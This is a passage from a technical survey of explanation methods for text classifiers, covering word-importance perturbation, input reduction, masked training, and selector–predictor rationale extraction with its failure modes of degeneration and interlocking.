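Substitution also assigns low importance to a word that is easy to predict from its context, even if the classifier relies on it. Suppose a language model gives "bad" a probability of 0.2 in "The film was not ___". Any other word leaves the toy model's score at −1, so the average score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The importance of "bad" is therefore 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6, compared with 2 for deletion. If the probability of "bad" were 0.99, its importance would be only 0.02.

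Drawing substitutes without regard to context would avoid this but would produce strange sentences. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches give the same results only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence rarely are.

### Input reduction

A model can remain confident when it is given strange text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words starting with the least important, a procedure they call input reduction. If the importance scores are accurate, the remaining words should be the ones that matter.

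The program calculates each word's leave-one-out score, which is how much the probability of the model's original answer drops when that word is removed. It removes the word with the lowest score, recalculates the scores for the shorter text, and continues as long as the answer stays the same. To run the model fewer times, Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients, and they report that this led to the same removals as testing each word. They also searched several orders of removal at once to look for the shortest text that kept the answer the same.

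On the toy model, input reduction works as intended. It removes "the", "film" and "was" and stops at "not bad", because removing either word would reverse the prediction.

The real models behaved differently. For a model that answered questions about a passage, Feng and colleagues shortened only the question. When they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A model that answered questions about pictures gave the same answer to "flower?" as to "What color is the flower?" A third model correctly labeled the sentence "Two man is dancing on the street" as contradicting a description of a man and a woman dancing in the street. It gave the same label when only "dancing" was left of the sentence. The shortened texts averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words, depending on the task.

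People couldn't do the same. On the passage questions, their score fell from 80.6 with the full question to 31.7 with the reduced one, and on the picture questions their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. The drop was smaller for contradictions, from 76% to 61%. When people saw a reduced text next to one with words removed at random, they preferred the reduced version only about half the time.

These results show that the models were overconfident. They had learned to choose an answer for every training example, but not to lower their confidence when a text didn't support any answer. The first word removed from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos". The passage named practice sites for two teams, so a person could no longer answer, but the model's confidence barely changed. A low leave-one-out score for "Broncos" would be correct here, because the model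 didn't need the word. Feng and colleagues consider this a fault in the model that the explanation correctly reveals.

The results also show two limits of the method. First, the words that preserve an answer may not be the ones the model originally relied on. The model repeated its answer when given only "did", but this doesn't show that it relied on "did" when it had the whole question. Second, removing a word that seemed unimportant can sharply change the importance scores. In another question, one such removal took "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A ranking for the full text therefore may not hold for a shorter one. All three models used recurrent networks to read text, so the size of these effects may differ in current models.

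Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced texts, while still training them on the full ones. Accuracy on the full texts hardly changed. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence fell to 0.52. People's score on the reduced passage questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened texts did not produce this improvement.

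### Training on masked text

Another remedy is to train the model to make the best prediction it can from incomplete text. Hase and colleagues point out that, for a finished model, replacing the words clearly caused the change in output. Asking what the model would have answered if such texts had been familiar means asking about a different model. They object to off-distribution inputs because the scores then depend on factors that people don't expect, such as the random starting values of the model's weights.

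To illustrate this, they imagine training BERT to rate the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just a mask token, so each word's importance is the model's output for that word minus its output for the mask token. But the training data contain no mask tokens, so they don't determine the model's output for one. Retraining from different starting values could change that output, which would shift every word's score.

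Their solution, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each training example with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This reduced accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On texts with missing words, accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the replacement methods almost disappeared. Hase and colleagues caution that the training may not completely remove the influence of the random starting values.

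Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) used a wider range of masking in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. In each training batch, they masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in half the examples and left the other half complete. They then tested the models on fully masked text, where a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary training, but not after masked training.

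They also used a statistical test to compare the models' hidden states on masked test examples with those on other masked texts. For models trained with masking, the test found almost no sign that the test examples were off-distribution. Such a test can miss a problem, so this result doesn't prove that there was none.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar found that masked training did not reduce accuracy on any of their 16 datasets, but it took up to about twice as many passes through the training data. On two synthetic datasets, some runs of the larger RoBERTa model failed to train reliably. Perturbation methods gave the most faithful explanations in their tests, but they did not measure how faithful these methods were without masked training because they considered their test invalid for those models. Testing an explanation by removing words creates the same off-distribution problem as producing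 one that way.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to Steerling-8B, a model that writes text, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They set two conditions for a faithful explanation. Agreement means that the importance scores predict the effect of a change to the input, such as masking a word, to within a chosen margin of error. Validity means that the model's training covered that kind of change. Steerling-8B is meant to provide validity because it is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked tokens and so sees masked text throughout its training. Ordinary perturbation methods can't guarantee validity.

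An explanation can meet the second condition without meeting the first. The toy model's output is valid for every combination of words, but its leave-one-out scores count the interaction between "not" and "bad" twice, so they overstate the effect of removing both words. Training on masked text would not correct this error.

The paper also does not establish agreement for Steerling-8B's input scores. It calculates them with integrated gradients, which follows a path from the mask token's embedding to the real token's embedding. Both embeddings occur in training, but the points between them do not correspond to any token. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, not its input scores.

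Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because the amount of computation and other design choices also differed, this comparison doesn't show the effect of masking alone. Very heavy masking did cause harm, however. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell about a quarter from its peak as the typical share of masked tokens rose toward 80% during training. In a later comparison, further training with about 80% masking left the MMLU score at 0.28, while training with evenly spread masking rates raised it to 0.42.

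All of these remedies change the model being explained. Learning to answer from incomplete text may lead a model to rely on different words, so explanations of the retrained model may not apply to the original. This matters less if the developer also deploys the retrained model, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar recommend. But having to retrain before deployment removes an advantage of post hoc methods, which can otherwise explain a model after something has gone wrong. Outside users of a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, so they have to choose how to fill the gaps. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting that choice along with the scores.

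## How do models learn to select the words they then predict from?

In rationale extraction, a selector keeps a few words of each text, and a predictor answers from those words alone. The predictor is trained on these shortened texts, which avoids a problem with perturbation methods, where the altered texts can be unlike those the model was trained on. Training the selector is harder because the training data usually give the correct label for each text but not the words that justify it, so the selector has to learn from how well the predictor does.

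### The selector and the predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design on which most later systems build. They wanted rationales that were short, formed phrases rather than scattered words, and were sufficient for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Training repeats four steps for each text:

1. The selector, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, gives each word t a probability pₜ of being kept.
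2. The program draws a random mask z from these probabilities. The value zₜ is 1 if it keeps word t and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The predictor, a separate network, receives only the kept words and predicts the label.
4. The program calculates the cost of the mask and adjusts both networks to reduce it.

The cost is

cost(z) = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The second term adds a penalty for every kept word. The third adds one for every switch between kept and dropped words, so a four-word phrase gets a smaller penalty than four scattered words. The researcher sets λ₁ and λ₂. In the simpler version, the program draws each word's mask value independently after the selector reads the text. In the other version, pₜ also depends on which earlier words the program has kept.

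The main advantage claimed for this design is that unselected words cannot reach the predictor. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, call this "certification of exclusion". A Shapley value of 0 does not guarantee this, as "bad" in the toy model shows. However, the selector reads the whole text, so an unselected word can still affect which words are selected. The selector and predictor may even learn to pass the label through meaningless tokens, a failure called degeneration.

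### Learning from sampled masks

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The program can compute gradients for the predictor by differentiating the loss for any given mask, but this doesn't work for the selector, because the mask is sampled. If pₜ rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the sampled value of zₜ usually stays the same, so the derivative is zero. Occasionally zₜ jumps from 0 to 1, where the derivative is undefined. The average loss over all masks does change smoothly with the probabilities, but computing it exactly requires evaluating 2^M masks for a text of M words.

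Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that estimates the gradient of this average from a few sampled masks. Let p(z) be the probability of mask z, and θ one of the selector's parameters. The average cost is Σ p(z) · cost(z). For a given mask, the cost doesn't depend on θ, so the gradient is

Σ cost(z) · ∂p(z)/∂θ.

The program can't estimate this sum by drawing masks from the selector, because the terms are not weighted by p(z). But the derivative of log p(z) is the derivative of p(z) divided by p(z), so ∂p(z)/∂θ = p(z) · ∂log p(z)/∂θ. Substituting this gives

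Σ p(z) · cost(z) · ∂log p(z)/∂θ,

which is the average of cost(z) · ∂log p(z)/∂θ over masks drawn from the selector. The program can therefore draw a few masks, calculate this product for each and take the mean.

The toy sentence shows how noisy the estimate can be. Suppose the predictor is the fixed toy model, the correct score is +1, λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 0.2. The selector always drops "the", "film" and "was", and keeps "not" and "bad" independently with probability 0.5 each, so four masks are equally likely. If θ is the probability of keeping "not", ∂log p(z)/∂θ is 2 when the mask keeps "not" and −2 when it doesn't.

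| Words kept | Squared error | Penalties | Cost | Gradient estimate for "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| "not" alone | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | +9.0 |
| "bad" alone | 9 | 0.3 | 9.3 | −18.6 |
| both | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.8 |

The average estimate is −2.7, so keeping "not" more often would lower the average cost. But the four individual estimates range from −18.6 to +9.0, and two have the wrong sign. The program needs many samples to average out the noise.

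Even with exact gradients, training can settle on a worse rationale than the best one. Of the 32 possible rationales, "not bad" has the lowest loss, 0.4. But suppose the selector starts by keeping each of the two words with probability 0.25. It then rarely keeps both, and keeping just one gives a higher loss than keeping neither. Training therefore lowers both probabilities until the selector keeps nothing, which gives a loss of 1. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that real models also tend to keep either nothing or the whole text.

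In practice, the predictor is learning at the same time as the selector, which adds a difficulty that *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) calls a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words are useful, but the predictor needs useful words to become competent.

### The beer-review experiment

Lei and colleagues tested their model on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste. These ratings tend to rise and fall together (their average correlation is 63.5%), so a model could predict the smell rating from comments about the taste. To reduce this problem, they trained a separate model for each aspect on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. They left out taste because it was still too closely correlated with the overall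 rating.

Annotators marked which aspects each sentence discussed in about 1,000 test reviews. Precision here is the percentage of selected words that come from sentences about the right aspect. The model's precision was 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate when it selected 14%, 7% and 7% of the words, respectively. A baseline that selected the words with the highest attention weights reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% with similar amounts of text.

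This measure is lenient because it counts "the" as correct if it comes from a sentence about smell, and it doesn't penalize the model for missing relevant words. It also measures agreement with annotators, so it is evidence of plausibility. The claim that the predictor used only the selected words is based on the architecture, not on this result.

On the beer reviews, a model that used only a few selected words had an error close to that of a model that read everything. A second experiment involved finding similar questions on a technical help forum, where questions often contain irrelevant detail. Using about 12% of the words, the model scored 54.6 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question and 60.0 for its title.

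### Masks that allow ordinary gradients

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, found REINFORCE unstable and instead used Gumbel-softmax, now a standard choice. It draws random noise first and then combines the noise with the selector's probability in a smooth formula:

z = σ([log(p/(1 − p)) + g₁ − g₀] / τ).

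Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The random numbers g₁ and g₀ come from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Once the program has drawn g₁ and g₀, a small change in p causes a small change in z, so ordinary gradients exist.

If p is 0.5 and g₁ − g₀ is 0.5, the mask value is 0.52 at a temperature of 5 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. High temperatures give steadier gradients, while low ones give masks closer to 0 or 1, so training often starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it. But even a mask value of 0.02 gives the predictor some information about the word. The straight-through version therefore rounds each value to 0 or 1 before passing the text to the predictor, then calculates the gradients as if it hadn't rounded. Each word is then either kept or removed entirely, but the gradients are only approximate.

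Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, designed a distribution that produces exact zeros and ones without this approximation. They called it HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution on which it is based. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which control the shape of the distribution. The program then draws a mask value in three steps:

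1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1 and calculate k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, for example with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Clip the result: values of t below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1.

Suppose a and b are both 0.5. If u is 0.1, t is about −0.06, so the mask value is 0. If u is 0.9, t is about 1.08, so the mask value is 1. If u is 0.5, the mask value is 0.575. About 16% of mask values are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1. The selector can make either outcome much more likely by changing a and b.

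HardKuma also makes it easier to control the length of the rationale. The probability that a mask value is 0 has an exact formula, so the program can calculate the expected number of selected words without sampling. Bastings and colleagues set a target for this number, and the program adjusts the length penalty during training until the model meets the target.

On the beer reviews, HardKuma selected 13% of the words for appearance, 7% for smell and 7% for palate, with a precision of 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8%. Bastings and colleagues' own version of the REINFORCE model reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%, so the largest gain was for palate. On film reviews with five sentiment classes, HardKuma was 45.8% accurate using about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for REINFORCE and 47.4% for a model that used the full text.

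The masks are not always binary, however. When a value between 0 and 1 is the most likely outcome for a word, the trained model uses an average value, so the word reaches the predictor at reduced strength. A reader who sees only the highlighted words can't tell which ones the model weakened. A mask value of exactly 0 still excludes a word completely.

### Training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoided joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has four steps:

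1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Give each word an importance score for that classifier's prediction. Any method will do, and Jain and colleagues tried gradients and attention weights.
3. Keep either the k highest-scoring words or the passage of k consecutive words with the highest total score.
4. Train a new classifier on these rationales alone.

The scoring method determines which words the new classifier can learn from. With k = 2, leave-one-out scores would select "not bad" from the toy sentence. Shapley values would select "not", but the second word would be arbitrary because the other four words all score 0.

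Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful "by construction" because the second classifier receives only the selected words, even if the scores in step 2 misrepresent the first classifier. The selected words therefore explain the second classifier's prediction, but they aren't guaranteed to explain the first's. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that FRESH can't show why it selected a rationale or how the second classifier used it.

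They compared FRESH with the REINFORCE model, using BERT in both and the same rationale length for both on each dataset. The table gives each method's best average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | REINFORCE | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topics of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
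| Findings of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH was also more consistent across runs with different random starting values. On the film-review sentences, its five runs scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while five runs of the REINFORCE model scored between 0.47 and 0.84. The best REINFORCE run beat FRESH, which suggests that the REINFORCE model can perform as well but is hard to train reliably.

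People judged the sentiment of film reviews with 92% accuracy from FRESH's passages, 84% from random passages of the same length, and 99% from passages chosen by people. For reading comprehension, the figures were 69%, 65% and 87%. The classifier's F1 score on that task was almost as high with FRESH's passages as with the full text, so FRESH's rationales can work well for a model while helping a person little more than random passages would.

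### Length targets and human rationales

A length penalty always favors shorter rationales, so a model may keep less text than the researcher intended. Paranjape and colleagues addressed this with an objective called the information bottleneck. The idea is to find a rationale Z that contains as little information as possible about the text X, but as much as possible about the label Y:

minimize I(X, Z) − β I(Z, Y).

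I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another, and β sets the balance between the two aims. Because these quantities are hard to calculate, Paranjape and colleagues derived a training objective that stands in for them. It adds a penalty to the ordinary prediction loss for each sentence, since their model mainly selects whole sentences:

p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π)).

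Here p is the probability of keeping the sentence, and π is the target share of sentences, such as 0.2. The penalty is 0 when p equals π and grows as p moves away from it. When π is 0.2, the penalty is 1.15 for p = 0.9 and 0.18 for p = 0.01. The selector therefore learns to depart from the target only for sentences where this improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

On a set of yes-or-no questions, this model kept 22% of the sentences on average, against a target of 20%. A model with a length penalty kept 4%, even though the penalty stopped applying below the target. The new objective also gave better predictions on all six datasets, though its F1 score on film reviews was 84.0, compared with 91.0 for the full text.

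Human rationales can narrow this gap. Paranjape and colleagues replaced the length term with one that rewards the selector for giving a high probability to sentences that annotators marked as evidence. With annotations for 25% of the training examples, the F1 score for checking factual claims rose from 84.7 to 88.8, close to the 89.5 for full text. On film reviews it rose only to 85.4. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, human rationales considerably improved the REINFORCE model on medical trials and slightly improved FRESH, but they helped neither model on reading comprehension. This kind of training teaches the selector what people regard as evidence, so it may make rationales more plausible without changing the guarantee that unselected words are excluded from the prediction.

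A rationale also doesn't show how the predictor interpreted the words it received. In one of Paranjape and colleagues' examples, the model classified a document as supporting the claim "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking". The document was about forced labor, and the model had probably treated "forced" and "unforced" as the same.

### Versions for transformers

Replacing recurrent networks with stronger language models did not automatically improve the rationales. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared BERT with a small recurrent network in the original design. On the smell ratings, the F1 score for agreement with annotated rationales was 41.8 for the recurrent network and 32.0 for BERT. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to transformers mixing information between positions, which makes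 the hidden states of different tokens so similar by the last layer that the selector has difficulty distinguishing relevant words from irrelevant ones.

PLMR uses the early layers of a transformer as the selector and the later layers as the predictor. The selector removes irrelevant tokens along the way. During training, the predictor uses information from the full text as a guide, but the finished model predicts from the rationale alone. PLMR's F1 scores were up to 9% higher than those of methods that use recurrent networks and up to 17% higher than those of earlier methods that use pretrained language models.

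Dai and Goebel addressed the chicken-and-egg problem with distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. They first trained a selector and predictor based on BERT. A smaller model then learned to match the larger model's final prediction and its selection probability for each token, while still training on the correct labels. Both models used straight-through Gumbel-softmax, with the temperature falling from 5 to 0.1.

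On film reviews, where the models kept about 10% of the tokens, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.2% with distillation. It reached 87.7% as an ordinary classifier with the full text, but without a larger model to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that reading fewer words helped. Dai and Goebel chose not to score the rationales against human ones. They argue that if biased training data lead a model to diagnose cancer from the name of a hospital, the hospital's name is the correct rationale and a useful warning.

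Liu and colleagues changed the selector's training objective. In "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to predict a positive rating. Once the selector has found one half, adding the other barely reduces the prediction loss, so training does little to push the selector toward the complete rationale. The second toy model, with "excellent" and "superb", has the same property, and a length penalty there would favor dropping one of the words.

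Liu and colleagues proposed an alternative to the usual training objective. They found that inputs containing features a network has learned tend to produce hidden vectors with a large norm (length), while unfamiliar inputs produce vectors close to zero. They trained the selector to choose words that give the predictor's hidden vector a large norm. The selected words matched human rationales better than those chosen under the usual objective on four text datasets, in tests that included recurrent networks and BERT. However, the norm is an indirect measure, and a match with human rationales doesn't show that it identifies the words the predictor relies on.

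Memory is the main obstacle to training on very long texts, because training normally stores intermediate results for every part of the text. MIL-BERT, which Cadigan and colleagues designed to select whole excerpts, avoids this by using two passes. The first pass scores every excerpt without storing the intermediate results needed to calculate gradients. The second processes only the selected excerpts and calculates gradients for those. Memory use therefore depends on the number of selected excerpts rather than the length of the text, although computation still grows with length.

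In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) replaced the two networks with one. Their model reads the full text and outputs a prediction and, for each class, a mask that gives every word a value between 0 and 1. During training, the program uses the mask to create two altered texts, one with the low-value words faded out and one with the high-value words faded out. The same model classifies both, and training favors masks for which the first text still leads to the correct class and the second doesn't. The classifier learns only from the original texts, so the rationales cannot reduce its accuracy by hiding words.

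On film reviews, this model had an F1 score of 0.975, compared with 0.930 for a selector and predictor and 0.965 for an ordinary classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its lead over the ordinary classifier to chance variation between training runs. Removing the words with the highest mask values reduced the probability of the correct class by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.21 for the selector and predictor. But the classifier never learned to handle the altered texts, so the unfamiliar input may have caused part of that drop. The model also reads every word before it answers, so its design no longer guarantees that unselected words played no part in the prediction.

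## When does a selected rationale fail to explain the prediction?

Training rewards a selector and predictor for short rationales that lead to correct predictions, but such rationales can still fail to explain those predictions. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this failure degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In their example, the selector predicts the label itself, then selects only the first word of a text with one label and only the last word of a text with the other. The predictor can then get the label right from the word's position.

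Suppose the selector shows the first word to signal "negative" and the last word to signal "positive". For "The film was not bad", it would show "bad", and the predictor would answer "positive". For "The film was bad", it would show "The", and the predictor would answer "negative". Both rationales are one word long and both answers are correct, but neither rationale gives a reason for its answer.

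Yu, Chang and colleagues found a less extreme case when they trained the model of Lei and colleagues on comments about the appearance of beers. The model tended to select color words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these comments start with the color, so the selector could use some colors to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full comments. The evidence is only suggestive, since a beer's color may affect how people rate its appearance.

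### An adversary that reads the unselected words

A degenerate rationale usually leaves the useful words behind. Yu, Chang and colleagues therefore added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector learns to help the predictor and hinder the complement predictor. Its loss includes the term

max(predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h, 0),

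where h is a margin that the researcher chooses. If h is 0.5 and the predictor's loss is 0.1, a complement loss of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.4, and a complement loss of 0.6 or more gives none.

In the example above, the degenerate selector leaves "The film was not" for the positive sentence and "film was bad" for the negative one, so the complement predictor can easily tell the two sentences apart. If the selector selected "not bad" and "bad" instead, it would leave "The film was" in both cases.

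A rationale is sufficient if it predicts the label as well as the full text does, comprehensive if the remaining words predict it worse by a set margin, and compact if it stays within limits on its length and number of pieces. The method comes with a theorem that a selector meeting all three conditions minimizes the training loss, provided that both predictors are powerful enough to use all the information they receive. If such a selector exists, one that leaves the useful words out of the rationale must have a higher loss.

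The theorem doesn't show that such a selector exists or that training will find one. For example, if every positive review contained both "excellent" and "superb", a one-word limit would make such a selector impossible, because selecting either word would leave the other unselected.

In tests on beer reviews, the complement predictor helped most with completeness. When the models kept about 20% of the words, it raised the share of annotated words they found from 80.0% to 85.2%. Yu, Chang and colleagues also tried a selector that first predicts the label and then uses that prediction to choose words. With 10% of the words kept, this selector raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1% but lowered precision from 86.1% to 68.4%, as one would expect if it was signaling the label. Adding the complement predictor raised precision to 85.7%, with accuracy at 86.2%.

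*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later reported less favorable results for the complement predictor. The F1 score for agreement with annotated rationales was slightly higher with the predictor than without it for smell (66.7 versus 65.9), but lower for appearance (68.2 versus 72.8).

Another weakness of the method is that it pushes useful words into the rationale but doesn't push useless ones out, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*. A selector could therefore include all the relevant words along with a coded signal, and the predictor could use only the signal. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that the extra words would make the code harder to spot.

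### Interlocking

A selector and predictor can also settle on ordinary text that isn't the best evidence, a problem Yu, Zhang and colleagues call interlocking. The predictor learns only from the words it receives, so it gets better at using those words but not others. If the selector then selects better evidence, the prediction gets worse, so the selector learns to avoid that evidence.

They illustrate this with a two-sentence text from which the selector shows one sentence. Sentence 1 is more informative than sentence 2. The table gives the loss for each combination.

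| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If both networks start with sentence 2, the loss is 2. Changing only the selector raises it to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20, so neither network can lower the loss by changing alone.

Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. Let p be the probability that the selector shows sentence 1. The average loss is p + 20(1 − p) with the first predictor and 10p + 2(1 − p) with the second. With the better predictor at each value of p, the loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. Training that reduces the loss in small steps will stay at p = 0.

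Yu, Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss always has this concave shape if the predictor adapts fully to each version of the selector. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in p, and taking the lowest of several straight lines at each value of p gives a concave curve. Such a curve can have a low point at each end, but it doesn't have to. If the predictor learned to use both sentences well, the loss would be a straight line from 2 down to 1, with no trap.

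To produce interlocking deliberately, they first trained a predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. They then trained it together with a selector to predict the palate rating. When the initial training lasted 20 passes, the basic model later selected the first sentence in every test review, although that sentence contained the annotated evidence in only 0.2% of them. It was still 75.6% accurate. The signs of interlocking were weaker without any manipulation. During the first seven passes, models for smell and palate selected comments on the beer overall in more than 20% of the reviews.

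One remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, with each word weighted by the selector's attention. Training updates the selector through this second predictor and penalizes differences between the two predictors' outputs. Only the original predictor remains after training, so the final prediction still depends on the selected words alone. On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised the F1 score from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell, but barely changed it for appearance. In the hardest palate test, with 20 passes of initial training, A2R failed as badly as the basic model.

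*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) also objects that A2R can't guarantee that it will escape interlocking and has a setting that needs tuning. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that earlier remedies generally only reduce the problem. They train the selector and predictor separately and search for a good selector with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies many candidates and keeps the best.

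### A shared encoder

In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the basic model produced its best rationales when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. This suggests that the predictor normally adapts to poor rationales before the selector has had time to improve. In their method, the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns text into hidden states, and only their small output layers are separate. Because the encoder also has to read full texts for the selector, it is less likely to specialize in the text the selector passes to the predictor.

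If this model fits the data perfectly, the predictor provably gives the same output for any two rationales made up entirely of uninformative tokens. A period therefore couldn't signal one label and a comma the other. But real models don't fit the data perfectly, and the theorem doesn't cover rationales that mix a coded signal with useful words.

The most direct test started with a selector that had already learned to signal the label by keeping or dropping the first token. When this signal was right about 75% of the time, the basic model then reached higher accuracy than FR (87.6% versus 84.8%), but its rationales had a much lower F1 score (8.8 versus 51.0), so accuracy was a poor guide to rationale quality in this test.

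With ordinary training, FR's F1 score for appearance was 82.8 against the basic model's 72.3, but for palate it was only 67.0 against 65.5. FR still made some odd choices, such as supporting a positive cleanliness rating in one hotel review with remarks about breakfast and friendly staff.

The 2023 paper on rationale-input alignment suggests detecting coded signals by checking whether the predictor also works on full texts. A predictor that relies on a code may be accurate on rationales but fail on the full text. Among five trained versions of the basic model on hotel reviews, those with higher full-text accuracy tended to have better rationales. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore train a separate predictor on full texts, freeze it, and use it to check the rationales during training. Since the frozen predictor never learns from rationales, it can't adapt to the selector's code.

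### Correlations created by selection

The selector can create a correlation that is absent from the original data, and the predictor can then learn from it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all containing periods, and the selector happens to keep a period in 80 of the positive ones and 20 of the negative ones. Of the rationales with a period, 80% are now positive.

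A token T is uninformative about the label Y if P(Y | T) = P(Y). But the predictor learns from P(Y | T, g), where g is the selector, and this can differ from P(Y) because the selector has read the rest of the text. Training can then strengthen the correlation between T and Y. Once the predictor associates periods with positive reviews, the selector can lower the loss by selecting periods in even more of them. Removing accidental cues from the data beforehand doesn't prevent this.

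Liu, Niu and colleagues tested what a predictor can learn from worthless rationales. They trained a selector to keep about a tenth of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments to judge the beer's smell reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor scored only about 58% on the same fragments, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the fragments contained little real evidence and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

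The 95% did not carry over to new reviews, so much of it may be memorization. A tenth of a typical review is about 14 words, which may be enough for the predictor to recognize the review. The full-text predictor may also have scored low partly because the fragments were unlike the text it was trained on. The experiment doesn't show the feedback loop, because this selector received no feedback about labels. It does show that a predictor can achieve a low training loss with worthless rationales. When that happens, the predictor's feedback does little to push the selector toward better ones.

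Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for such patterns. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker selects words from each review and learns to make the predictor give the wrong label. With two classes, it minimizes the predictor's loss measured against the opposite label, 1 − Y.
2. The selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor also learns to give each class a probability of 0.5 when it receives the attacker's words.

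If the predictor treats a period as a positive sign, the attacker can give it a period from a negative review. The second step then trains the predictor to treat periods as uninformative. Phrases that express approval are harder to find in negative reviews, so the attacker has fewer of them to select.

Some negative reviews contain praise, and the attacker may select it. Liu, Niu and colleagues calculated that the predictor would still assign a positive phrase at least a 0.75 probability of being positive, as long as the phrase is no more common in negative reviews than in positive ones. But the same calculation applies to a period that occurs in every review. If the selector shows the period for all positive reviews and the attacker shows it for all negative ones, the predictor's best output is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is also 0.75. The correction therefore weakens the code without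 eliminating it. A phrase found only in positive reviews can reach a probability of 1, so the selector can score higher by choosing real evidence.

Adding the attacker raised the basic model's F1 score by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine tests on beer reviews (three aspects at three rationale lengths). Adding it to FR also helped. Attacks on the ordinary predictor succeeded very often, but after the correction their success rate fell to about 50%, the level of random guessing. This is a limited test of robustness because the predictor had been trained against the same kind of attack.

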